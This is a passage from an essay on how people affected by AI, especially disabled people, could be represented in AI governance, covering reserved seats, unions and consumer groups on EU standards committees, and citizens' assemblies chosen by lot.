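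Both software faults came to light through a lawsuit, and in Jacobs's case because somebody could make the designer redo a calculation in public. A competent tester with no experience of disability could have found them before launch, but recipients had a much stronger reason to ask. The company's president said that, as far as his staff knew, they were doing it the right way. Dobbs knew within minutes that 32 hours would not be enough. This is a more modest version of the argument from knowledge. Affected people may not understand what has gone wrong in a system, but they quickly notice that something has and keep pursuing it.

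Even perfect code would not have settled how much care to provide. Upturn, an American group that studies technology and justice, argues that adjusting such algorithms can reduce harm but does not solve the political problem that home care is not yet a right. A recipient on the committee could have argued for more hours, but the legislature would still have controlled the budget.

### When shared experience is worth its costs

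Descriptive representation means having a member who shares the experience of the people affected. *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (Mansbridge, 1999) is the standard account of when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge was writing about legislatures, but most of her reasoning also applies to committees.

Mansbridge thinks the greatest drawback is essentialism, the assumption that everyone in a group shares one nature, so that any woman can stand for all women. Another is weaker accountability, because people may trust a representative who resembles them and stop checking what she does. Mansbridge thinks the loss of talent is usually negligible, except when a group is missing for reasons connected with ability to do the job. That exception could apply to a technical standards committee, where most members are there because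 of their training, unless the committee pays for the preparation and support that a lay member needs.

Critics also ask where such claims would end, since left-handed people could demand seats too. Mansbridge answers that left-handed people need a voice only when their experience bears on the decision, as when a body discusses the design of surgical instruments. By the same test, a committee on voice-operated software needs people with speech impairments more than it needs wheelchair users.

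She then names four conditions under which the benefits are most likely to exceed the costs.

**Distrust.** When one group has long dominated another, the dominant group stops listening and the other stops speaking frankly. Mansbridge gives the example of Birch Bayh, a sympathetic senator who offered campaigners for women's equality different wording for their constitutional amendment. She thinks the wording might have saved the amendment, but the campaigners rejected it, partly because they distrusted Bayh and a young aide who reportedly called them hysterical. Such distrust was plainly present in Arkansas, where recipients had to sue to find out how the state calculated their care. It is less clearly present when a bank's software rejects a loan applicant who has never dealt with that bank before.

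**Interests not yet worked out.** On a new issue, parties have no settled positions and candidates have made no promises, so voters can only choose someone likely to react as they would. In 1993 Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black member of the US Senate, objected to an amendment renewing a design patent that featured the Confederate flag, and she persuaded enough senators to defeat it. She had almost certainly never mentioned the subject in her campaign. This condition fits AI best, because few people have had reason to form a view on how a care assessment should weigh diabetes. But a tenant who never learns that a program scored her has no experience of it to draw on.

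Reserved seats can help groups with a history of being treated as unfit to rule, because seeing their members in office changes what everyone else believes about them. As evidence of that history, Mansbridge looks for signs such as a past denial of the vote. People with intellectual disabilities clearly qualify, since many countries still deny them the power to make legal decisions. AI subjects as a class do not, because they include rich and poor borrowers alike and have never been barred from office as a group.

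**Low legitimacy.** Members of a group may doubt that a body has any right to decide for them, and may accept its decisions more readily if some of its members are like them. It is hard to judge whether this applies to AI, because most people have never heard of the committees that write AI standards. The benefit may also be smaller than this suggests. In *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited* (2023), Mansbridge accepts another scholar's finding that Black constituents feel better represented by Black representatives but do not come to trust the wider system more.

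Disabled people who depend on state care come close to meeting all four conditions, while "AI subjects" in general clearly meet only one. Mansbridge's account therefore supports seats for particular groups with a history of exclusion, on bodies whose decisions heavily affect them. It gives little support to a single seat for everyone affected by AI.

It also suggests that one seat is rarely enough, although one person can in theory put a point of view to a committee. Mansbridge argues that members of a disadvantaged group develop ideas together, find it easier to dissent in company, and need enough people to cover the subcommittees where much of the work happens. Above all, they disagree with one another. In Arkansas, one recipient could not have spoken both for people already receiving care, who wanted the formula stopped, and for people waiting for care, who urgently needed some method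 of awarding hours.

In 1999 Mansbridge warned against permanent quotas, which she considered rigid and essentialist. By 2023 she was far more favourable to some quotas outside the United States, citing research on rules requiring parties to nominate more women. An AI governance body could take account of both views by reserving seats for a fixed term and then reviewing which groups still need them.

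### Why not just interview people?

A sceptic could accept that affected people have useful knowledge but argue that they don't need a seat, because researchers could interview them and take the findings to the committee. For many purposes this would work better, since interviews can cover a wider range of experience than one committee member has. In Arkansas, for example, forty interviews could have included people with diabetes, people with cerebral palsy, amputees and people on the waiting list.

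One weakness of interviews is that the interviewer chooses the questions. Nobody would have thought to ask Moseley-Braun's constituents about design patents. Mansbridge argues that discussion is open-ended, which favours people close to the issue because they can react to whatever comes up. Interviews also tend to happen once, early on, but a system keeps changing. The version without diabetes was chosen when the software company put the method into practice, and an interview about the assessment questions would not have revealed that choice.

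Arkansas's bigger problem was that officials didn't have to act on what they were told. Hundreds of recipients complained. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, nine won, mostly on procedural grounds. Fries had advised the state to phase in the new system, and officials ignored him too. His experience suggests that a seat with only the power to advise may achieve no more than an interview. A member needs at least the right to see results, demand a test and get a reasoned answer. Officials could also give a reasoned answer to people they interview, as the UN committee asks governments to do after a consultation.

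A broad set of interviews and a trial on real cases would probably provide more knowledge than one reserved seat, so the case for a seat depends more on the other two arguments. An interviewer selects and summarises what people told her, and she works for whoever commissioned the study, which creates the conflict described in the argument from interests. People who have answered questions about a decision have still had no part in making it.

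### What disability organisations and legal writers ask for

European disability organisations have concentrated on getting the law enforced. In October 2025 the European Disability Forum, an umbrella body for disabled people's organisations, presented a new edition of its guide to implementing the EU's AI Act. Autism-Europe's *Towards Inclusive AI Governance* describes a programme in which national organisations make early contact with the authorities that enforce the Act and with equality bodies, which can request documents when fundamental rights are at stake. The organisations would also take part in consultations, offer expertise, and complain when a system fails requirements on accessibility or bias. The Forum also urged them to work with consumer and digital rights groups. Autism-Europe is particularly worried about software intended to read emotions, because it may misinterpret how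 autistic people communicate.

CERMI, Spain's national umbrella organisation of disabled people, is first listing the AI systems it uses, teaching its own people about AI, and testing projects that support its campaigns, so that it can help shape national policy. Both programmes depend on organisations with staff and expertise, and in Autism-Europe's account neither centres on reserved seats.

The American response on the AI Action Plan, which relies mainly on academic research, puts more weight on who builds the technology. It asks for open-source AI, whose code and training data outsiders can examine and change, so that disabled people can adapt tools and check whether the data represent them. It distinguishes direct bias, which a disabled person faces when using AI, from indirect bias, which occurs when somebody else uses AI on data about her. In one study it cites, ChatGPT compared two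 versions of a CV and usually picked the one that omitted a disability-related award, scholarship and presentation. An applicant harmed this way is an AI subject, and better tools for AI users would not help her. The response calls for standards and oversight, but it says regulation will probably be the least effective remedy because legislation is slow.

Some legal scholars want to go further and make participation a right. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, describe a growing number of laws that give affected groups a say. The EU's data protection law requires organisations to consult these groups when assessing the impact of some data processing, and Colorado's facial recognition law created a task force that had to include them. Many of these provisions are weak. California's draft rules of November 2024, for example, said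 only that a company's risk assessment "may involve" outsiders such as consumers or advocacy groups. Kaminski and Malgieri attribute this weakness to an odd alliance between campaigners who want communities to govern technology and managers who want to reduce risk. The managers see consultation as a way to run a system more safely, and they rarely consider abandoning the system.

Under one proposal, affected people would be rights-holders, with a group right to contest AI. A group could challenge a running system's outputs, and a successful challenge could change the system's design or affect whether it stays in use. This would fill a gap left by individual appeals. As Tech Policy Press points out, a person who wins an appeal over home care hours gets them back, but the algorithm stays the same and the next person has to appeal too.

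A seat on the design body gives affected people a chance to prevent harm, while a right to contest applies after the harm has begun. Kaminski and Malgieri consider participation necessary but insufficient without other forms of accountability, and they expect people to use their collective rights through both existing and new groups. In Arkansas, the existing group was a legal aid office, and Ledgerwood knew whom to call because he had needed a lawyer before.

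## The case for consumer groups, unions and other standing organisations

Legal Aid of Arkansas had the advantage of already existing when the home care cuts began. The same advantage is the main reason for sending permanent organisations, such as trade unions and consumer groups, to the committees that write AI standards. Their paid staff can learn an obscure procedure and keep working on it for years, which few affected people could do alone.

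Europe offers the best test of the idea. CEN and CENELEC are private standards organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, and in 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the two organisations to write standards to support the AI Act.

### Why stamina counts

For *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) interviewed people involved in standards work. A standard usually takes two to five years, and closer to five in a new field like AI. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represents the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) on JTC 21, said that each standard takes between two and ten hours a month. The load is heaviest near the end, when the experts negotiate over proposed changes. One standard could therefore take from about 50 to 600 hours, and the committee writes many at once. Late in 2025,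 the experts on a single draft on risk management were working through more than 400 "reconsideration requests", according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

Representatives also have to attend regularly. Civil society representatives told Galvagna that they had to attend nearly every meeting of a working group to have any influence on it. Saint-Aubin advised starting early, in the less important stages, because the other experts disregard people who turn up only for the decisive ones. Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress said that missing one meeting could leave an inexperienced representative unsure what the group was discussing. Some national consumer groups lost their good standing under their standards body's rules because they missed meetings, and the body then ignored their contributions.

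An individual can hardly work like this for five years while managing a job or an illness, whereas a union can send a colleague when its representative is unavailable. The pace is even harder for a member who has to wait for an Easy Read version of each draft, especially now that JTC 21 sets strict time limits for resolving comments.

Expertise matters because non-experts can miss important choices made in technical definitions. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard on managing AI systems, treats "risk" as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* that large American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use the international standard for quality management. An expert who sat on both committees said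 that the standard's definition of risk would have let companies weigh measures to protect people's rights against "opportunity and profit". The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and the committee eventually wrote a separate European standard.

A tenant rejected by a scoring program would have a lot to lose from that definition, but she would be unlikely to find it in a document about management systems. Finding it took people who knew both texts, though they weren't necessarily from unions or consumer groups. CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes ETUC as an active contributor to the European standard, but the Commission also examined ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable. The episode is good evidence that someone with expertise has to protect the public's interests, but weaker evidence about who that should be.

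Secrecy also gives permanent organisations an advantage. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that cooperate in their work, and under their code of conduct participants may not reveal who else took part without consent. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents took nine months. An organisation that has been through this once can pass on what it learned to the next person it sends.

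### Four organisations with a right to be there

EU law recognises that industry would otherwise have these committees largely to itself. Regulation 1025/2012, the law on European standardisation, requires the standards organisations to involve groups that represent certain interests. An annex to the law, Annex III, lists the categories, and the Commission funds one organisation in each. The "Annex III organisations" all follow JTC 21, but not equally closely. In a reply of February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described their roles and average yearly grants:

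| Interest | Organisation | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | Small Business Standards (SBS) | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| Consumers | ANEC | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| Environment | ECOS | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| Workers | ETUC | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness and takes part in several working groups |

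The grants cover standards of every kind, from household appliances to AI. Saint-Aubin thought an organisation would probably need more than one full-time expert for the relevant AI standards alone. Private foundations fill some of the gap. One of them, the European AI & Society Fund, paid for ANEC to set up a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries in 2025.

These organisations can influence standards without voting. ANEC may place a representative on any CEN or CENELEC committee or working group, and its experts can read drafts, propose text and submit comments. The working groups write the standards by consensus, so a persuasive expert can change a draft.

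The national standards bodies have the votes. Since 2017 ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have also had a "right of opinion", which lets them put a formal view of a draft on record. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC see a register of these opinions at each meeting, but under CEN and CENELEC's own rules an opinion "does not affect the outcome of the vote". In slides for a January 2026 event run by CEN and CENELEC (2026), ETUC called the right "nice to have" but said it had "limited teeth" and was rarely used by ETUC. To influence the votes, ETUC would need an expert in each of the 34 national bodies, and it does not have that many.

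Disabled people have no category of their own in Annex III. An organisation of disabled people can reach JTC 21 in three main ways, all of them open to other civil society groups as well:

- It can join its national standards body and ask for a place in the national delegation. This is the only route that leads towards a vote.
- It can join ANEC's working group on digital issues, which briefs the experts who represent consumers.
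- It can apply to become a liaison or partner organisation, which may attend, read drafts and comment, but mostly as an observer and without a vote.

A liaison organisation needs member organisations or businesses in at least four of the countries. The European Disability Forum, an umbrella body, should meet that condition easily, but a People First club could not. Even among the groups with relevant expertise that Galvagna surveyed at a workshop, fewer than a quarter qualified.

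ETUC's newsletter on the JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 listed several non-profit participants besides the Annex III organisations, including Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, and the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children. It listed no organisation of disabled people, although the list was not complete. Equinet and ANEC, which campaigns for accessible products, both work on disability. But Equinet is a network of public bodies and ANEC is a consumer association, and the UN committee ranks such intermediaries below organisations run by disabled people. The consumer category also doesn't fit a man whose home care depends on an algorithm very well, because he hasn't bought anything.

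### How many of the experts come from industry

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to reconstruct it, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and published the results in January 2025. It identified 143 people who said they took part, or whom others described as taking part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies (55% together), 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) came from civil society. Some members don't advertise their role, and the researchers could not confirm every claim, so the percentages are approximate.

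European Commission officials said in their *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the full list had more than 200 experts. They accepted that industry had a majority, but called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. They added that civil society had clearly more experts here than in the standards work for other product safety laws.

A year later the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts in a survey launched in March 2025 by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness. That is not far from Corporate Europe Observatory's count, in which everyone outside companies and consultancies came to 45% of the sample. Differences in who answered a survey or kept a LinkedIn profile could account for the gap. The Commission's total also combines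 campaigners with officials and professors, so it gives no reason to think that the 9% figure for civil society is badly wrong.

The imbalance matters more in the national bodies, because they vote. Corporate Europe Observatory put civil society at 4% of the French AI committee, and found two civil society members among the 89 on the British one. A multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled mistaking the similar opinions of people from seven countries in a meeting for consensus, before realising that they all had the same line manager.

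Headcounts can also understate influence. An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. With so few people writing, one well-prepared union expert who attends every meeting could have far more influence than her share of the membership suggests. This is the most persuasive argument for standing organisations. SBS's leadership of an important working group suggests that the approach can succeed, although SBS represents businesses, some of which sell AI.

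### Six late drafts and a small group

The standards fell badly behind schedule. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows the original deadline of April 2025 moving to August 2026, the month in which the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems were then due to apply. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures:

1. A small drafting group of "already-active experts" would finish six of the most delayed drafts.
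2. The ordinary working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments.
3. Each draft would go to public enquiry, the stage at which anyone in a member country can comment.
4. If the national bodies supported it at that stage, CEN and CENELEC would skip the usual final vote and publish. Comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version.

CEN and CENELEC said they had consulted the Annex III organisations and that the enquiry kept the process open. Commission officials backed the change and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The law firm CMS reported that critics thought a smaller drafting group and shortened steps would weaken consensus, and that drafters inside the system expected serious harm to standardisation. The fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, so they covered some of the issues that matter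 most to AI subjects.

In its January 2026 slides, ETUC complained more broadly that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part. Its representative Natalia Giorgi had already told Corporate Europe Observatory that decisions about fundamental rights should not go to private organisations at all. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the EESC, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and other civil society groups, asks for adequate funding, simpler access and clearer governance of technical committees.

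Dropping the final vote did little direct harm to the Annex III organisations, which had never had a vote. They lost more in the working groups, where their influence had depended on helping to write the text and they could now mainly comment on it. Groups outside the committee had more reason to object. If a deaf association spotted a flaw in the bias standard during the enquiry, the standard might still be published with that flaw, and companies could use the flawed version until the committee revised it.

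Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, before the boards made this decision. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants declare their clients, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission replied that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups, because they would exclude the companies that make AI systems.

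The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She also urged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Her finding concerned the Commission's conduct and did not settle whether CEN and CENELEC were right to use a small drafting group.

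In July, CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the first standard written to support the Act, more than a year after the original deadline. It covers quality management, the subject of the long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. The standard can have legal effect only after the European Commission reviews it and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to make the delayed standards available in the last quarter of 2026.

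### The professionals in the room

A self-advocate might find the case for standing organisations familiar, because the parents who published *We Speak for Them* also had an organisation, experience and good intentions. That case starts from the claim that the work is too hard for the people it affects, and opponents of the early Swedish clubs said much the same about the clubs' members.

Standards bodies also create some of the difficulty themselves. They choose to keep drafts confidential, and they could pay for plain-language summaries or hold fewer, better-prepared meetings. Other difficulties would remain under any rules, because someone has to compare hundreds of proposed amendments and know what each would do to the text. The argument from stamina is a strong description of how committees work now, but it doesn't justify all of their practices.

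Unions and consumer groups have a good reply to the comparison with parents. A union answers to the workers it represents, whereas the parents' association answered to parents, and the children it spoke for had no vote in it. ETUC's member organisations, mostly national union confederations, elect its leaders at a congress every four years. Consumer organisations in each country nominate that country's member of ANEC's general assembly. An Annex III organisation must also have a mandate from national organisations in at least two-thirds of EU member states. On paper, this is better authorisation than a governor's appointment to an American disability council.

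In practice, a warehouse worker may vote for her branch officers, but several further rounds of elections and appointments separate her from the expert who discusses risk management in JTC 21. Saint-Aubin told Galvagna that national unions were more interested in standards with tangible effects on workers, such as health and safety, and did not prioritise AI. ANEC's Chiara Giovannini once asked a coalition of fifteen groups that specialise in AI policy how to reword the Act's ambiguous requirements, but received no feedback. Members can remove a representative only if they know what she has been doing, and in this case even the specialists were not following the work closely.

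Confidentiality makes this worse. ETUC can report in its newsletter that a draft on bias is late, but it refers readers to their national standards body for details. The warehouse worker can't compare the draft with what her representative argued for until the public enquiry, when most of the negotiating is over.

The reply is weaker for consumers than for workers. People join a union and pay dues, but most people who buy a phone never join a consumer organisation, so they have no vote on who represents them at ANEC. ANEC also depends on money from the Commission, which requests the AI standards and later decides whether to approve them. The Commission's own evaluation found that EU funding covers most of the Annex III organisations' costs of taking part. That doesn't prove that the funding affects what they say, and without it they might not be there. But the UN committee has good reason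 to ask that disabled people's organisations be independent of public authorities.

Even a perfectly democratic union answers only to its members, who may not be the people a system is used to assess. In Arkansas, for example, a union of the nurses who assessed home care recipients would have been an organisation *of* nurses and, at best, one *for* recipients. It might have asked the state to give nurses back their discretion. Some recipients would have agreed, but one who had lost out under a nurse's decision might have preferred a published formula that gave more hours.

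Standing organisations therefore have the strongest claim where the affected people are already their members, as with software that sets shifts or monitors warehouse staff. Their claim is much weaker for job applicants, tenants and people who receive care. Galvagna suggests widening the categories in Annex III, with a matching increase in funding, and paying for a central hub to help specialists from other groups contribute. The wider categories could include organisations of disabled people, which would then have the same rights as ANEC but, like ANEC, no vote.

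A hub could also bring in people with direct experience, if it paid for the time and support they need. A woman with a speech impairment could explain why a fairness test for video interviews must cover people like her without sitting through five years of meetings, as long as she saw the draft while the experts could still change it. An organisation that follows the work all year is well placed to tell her when to comment.

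## The case for choosing members of the public by lot

Unions and consumer groups have little to offer a tenant turned down by a letting agency's program, because she belongs to no association of rejected tenants. AI's users are even more varied, so it is hard to say who could fill a seat reserved for them. According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026.

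Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, thinks the answer is to pick ordinary people at random rather than look for spokespeople. She and two co-writers made an early case for this in a magazine article, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). Selection by lot, or sortition, means filling a panel by random draw, usually adjusted so that it mirrors the population on a few traits. A large panel of this kind is often called a citizens' assembly.

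### Traits that nobody thought to list

The greatest strength of a random draw is that nobody has to decide in advance whose experience matters, as somebody must with a reserved seat. Nobody planning the Arkansas care formula would have thought to reserve a seat for a person with diabetes, the condition that its software left out. More than one in ten American adults has diabetes, so the chance that a random panel of 100 adults would include nobody with it is below one in 30,000. A member with diabetes might still have missed the fault, but she would have been there to ask how the software handled her condition.

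A lot also reaches people who have never joined anything, and if a computer picks the speakers, nobody can pick the agreeable ones.

The members then get time and information that poll respondents lack. Few people have a ready opinion on how large a gap between groups should count as a fault in a hiring test. After several days of evidence and argument, a hundred people probably would have one, and their view is a reasonable guide to what the wider public would think if everyone could go through the same process.

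### From ten thousand letters to a recommendation

Suppose a city wants a panel of 100 to advise on software that ranks applicants for social housing.

1. The organisers post invitations to 10,000 addresses picked at random.
2. Perhaps 400 people volunteer, and give their age, sex, district and education on a short form.
3. A computer draws 100 of the volunteers so that the panel matches the city on those traits. If graduates are half the volunteers but a third of the city, they get 33 places, and a volunteer without a degree has about twice a graduate's chance of selection.
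4. The members read briefing papers, ideally ones that people on different sides have checked, and question experts.
5. They talk in small groups with a facilitator, then meet together to draft proposals.
6. They vote, and hand their recommendations to the city, which decides what to do with them.

The *Assembling an Assembly Guide* by DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes these assemblies, also covers the work before and after the meetings, including the budget and the choice of question. The ideal in *Reimagining Democracy for AI* is that everyone has a roughly equal chance of selection. In practice, the invitations come closer to that ideal than the panel does. Someone who can't read the letter, or who lives in an institution missing from the address list, drops out before the computer draws a name. A draw from the electoral roll would leave out most migrants and refugees.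 The third step corrects only for traits recorded on the form.

A citizens' assembly is slow, though faster than a standards committee. The 150 members of France's climate convention met for seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*. A panel like that could not have compared 400 amendments to a draft on risk management. Xiyue (2026) suggests a sensible division of labour in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. Assemblies would set values and acceptable levels of risk beforehand, and afterwards review whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical failures, and officials would handle emergencies within limits that an assembly helped to set.

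### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to write a "constitution" for an AI model, a list of principles for choosing between possible answers. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a list of this kind, and the 2023 project is the best-known early trial of public input in AI.

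*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 1,002 American adults, supplied by a survey company, that matched the population on age, gender, income and region. The company filled quotas rather than drawing lots, so the sample couldn't be assumed to match the population on other traits. Its tools didn't allow a quota for race. The researchers also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends and family, because a pilot without the screen had produced poor data. The screen may have excluded many AI subjects, since people can be judged by the technology without having heard of it.

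Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and demands that this kind of training couldn't meet, which left 275 statements.

To choose among these, they sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. The cut-off worked out at 0.723. A statement with 90% support in both groups would score 0.81 and get in. A statement with 99% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.59 and fail, even if it had a large overall majority.

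This method protects a sizeable bloc of opinion from being outvoted, but not a small group scattered across both blocs, such as people with speech impairments. If a demand mattered a great deal to them but everyone else pressed "pass", it would fail, because the method counts only agreement.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, and did as well at language and mathematics. The public, unlike Anthropic's staff, had also asked for a principle favouring answers that are accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities. The drop in bias was comparatively large on disability.

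That is the principle that survived. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, published in March 2024, reports that the company added it to Claude's real constitution and kept most of the principles it had published the year before. Supporters of mirroring can fairly claim this as a success, since a cross-section of the public raised disabled people's needs without anyone holding a reserved seat. The principle is rather general, though. A People First group might have asked for something a tester could check, such as answers in Easy Read on request.

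### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic did not repeat the exercise for its next constitution. By Landemore's account, a small internal team wrote the January 2026 version with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, but not from the public. The company turned to larger surveys instead. In 2025 its AI interviewer questioned about 81,000 Claude users, and late that year it surveyed 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI. Anthropic (2026) reported that 36% of the Americans surveyed put helping people with disabilities among their top three hopes for AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Respondents answered alone and without a briefing, so this was opinion research. It was much better opinion research than the 2023 trial, but it gave nobody a part in a decision.

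OpenAI tried something closer to the 2023 trial in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found agreement about 80% of the time. Where people disagreed with the document, researchers and AI models drafted changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. It admits that it did not check the final proposals with the participants, that they had to read English, and that they judged answers without weighing one principle against another.

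Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab comes closer to the full process. Its method, Deliberative Polling, surveys a representative sample before and after its members read balanced briefings, question experts and talk in small groups. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. The forum involved six companies, including Microsoft, Meta and PayPal, and 503 people from the United States and India. Academics and non-profit groups vetted the briefing. Participants were happy to let agents do low-risk tasks but were wary of medical and financial ones without safeguards, such as a user's approval before the agent completed an action. They also wanted agents to ask people about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

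Cohere's chief AI officer said the results reinforced the company's existing priorities. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists the findings but does not commit the company to changing any product.

All of these exercises concerned AI users, but a month before the agents forum, the same lab ran one about AI subjects. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* dealt with Colorado's AI law, which covers software that makes predictions and decisions about people, including in work, healthcare and housing. The lab compared 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado with control groups of 273 and 67. The control groups help separate the effect of deliberation from other influences on people's views that month.

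*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya et al., 2024) sets out a scale called the Democracy Levels for comparing such exercises by how much power they give the public. At the lower levels, the public's view only informs a decision that a company or regulator makes alone, while at higher levels the result is binding. The company exercises all belong near the bottom of the scale.

### A citizens' track in Geneva

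A coalition called the Citizens' Track on AI wants governments to build such deliberation into international meetings. *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*, published by Connected by Data, the British campaign group that acts as the coalition's interim secretariat, traces the idea to a symposium held alongside the India AI Impact Summit. The coalition launched in Geneva on 7 July 2026, during the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The next day it held a workshop at the Palais des Nations to plan for the Geneva AI Summit, scheduled for 21 and 22 June 2027 (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

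In its white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies and colleagues, 2026), the coalition asks the leaders of these meetings to create "docking points", set places in the process where officials hear and engage with the results of public deliberation. It also asks funders to pay for grassroots assemblies and for ways to connect them with global meetings. By September, the coalition was holding workshops online and in the United States to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

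Only part of this scheme would choose people by lot. Connected by Data distinguishes short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies, which differ in how they recruit people. A People First group could presumably hold a community assembly and send the results to Geneva, which would bring the scheme closer to self-advocacy than its name suggests. But the supporters shown on the Citizens' Track on AI website include groups for women and young people and, judging by their names, no organisation of disabled people.

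Advocates of assemblies disagree about whether to create a global one. In a paper for the 2025 Paris summit, DemocracyNext objected that no global public authority "with teeth" exists to carry out such an assembly's decisions, and proposed local and regional assemblies instead. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue for a global assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They think rival companies and countries would slow down together if each could trust that the others were doing so, which requires a witness that all sides believe. For this role, they propose an assembly that is representative of humanity and independent of both AI companies and governments.

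Landemore proposes starting with a consultation through the big chatbots, which could produce a draft statement of principles within months. People would then improve the draft by deliberating online, and national assemblies and a global one could later amend or replace it. She concedes that the first stage would be unrepresentative, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and later generations corrected them. Self-advocates may find this less reassuring, because they were the ones who had to correct *We Speak for Them*. The first stage would also miss people who are subject to AI but do not use it.

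### Who goes missing from a panel of a hundred

The chance that a panel chosen by lot includes no one from a particular group is easy to calculate. If the group makes up a share *p* of the population, each member drawn has a 1 − *p* chance of coming from outside it, so the chance that all *n* members do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Group's share of the population | Chance that a committee of 17 has none | Chance that a panel of 100 has none | Chance that a sample of 1,000 has none |
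|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 84% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

A common estimate is that about 1% of people have an intellectual disability. A panel of 100 drawn by lot would therefore have no members with an intellectual disability 37% of the time, and only one such member another 37% of the time. Organisers who wanted to be 95% sure of including at least one would need 299 members. For a group that makes up one in a thousand people, they would need about 3,000.

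These figures hold only if everyone is equally likely to accept an invitation. If people with intellectual disabilities volunteered half as often as others, and the form didn't ask about disability, the 37% chance of including none would rise to about 61%. Larger samples also help less than they appear to in the table, because people deliberate in small groups. A sample of 1,000 should contain about ten people with an intellectual disability, but a discussion group of ten would still have a 90% chance of including none.

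Arkansas had roughly 8,500 home care recipients among about 2.3 million adults, or less than 0.4%. A random panel of 100 adults would have included none of them about 70% of the time. Even a panel that matched the state's population as closely as possible would have given at least 99 of its 100 places to people whose care did not depend on the formula. Representative panels suit decisions that affect everybody to a similar degree, such as how a popular chatbot should behave, but they are poorly suited to decisions where a few people bear nearly all of the consequences.

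The usual remedy is over-sampling, or drawing more members from a group than its share of the population would give it. Organisers could fill ten of the 100 places by a separate draw among people with intellectual disabilities. Each person in that group would then be eleven times as likely to get a place as anyone else. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) reports that the research project EU-CIEMBLY has urged the EU to plan its assemblies around people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once.

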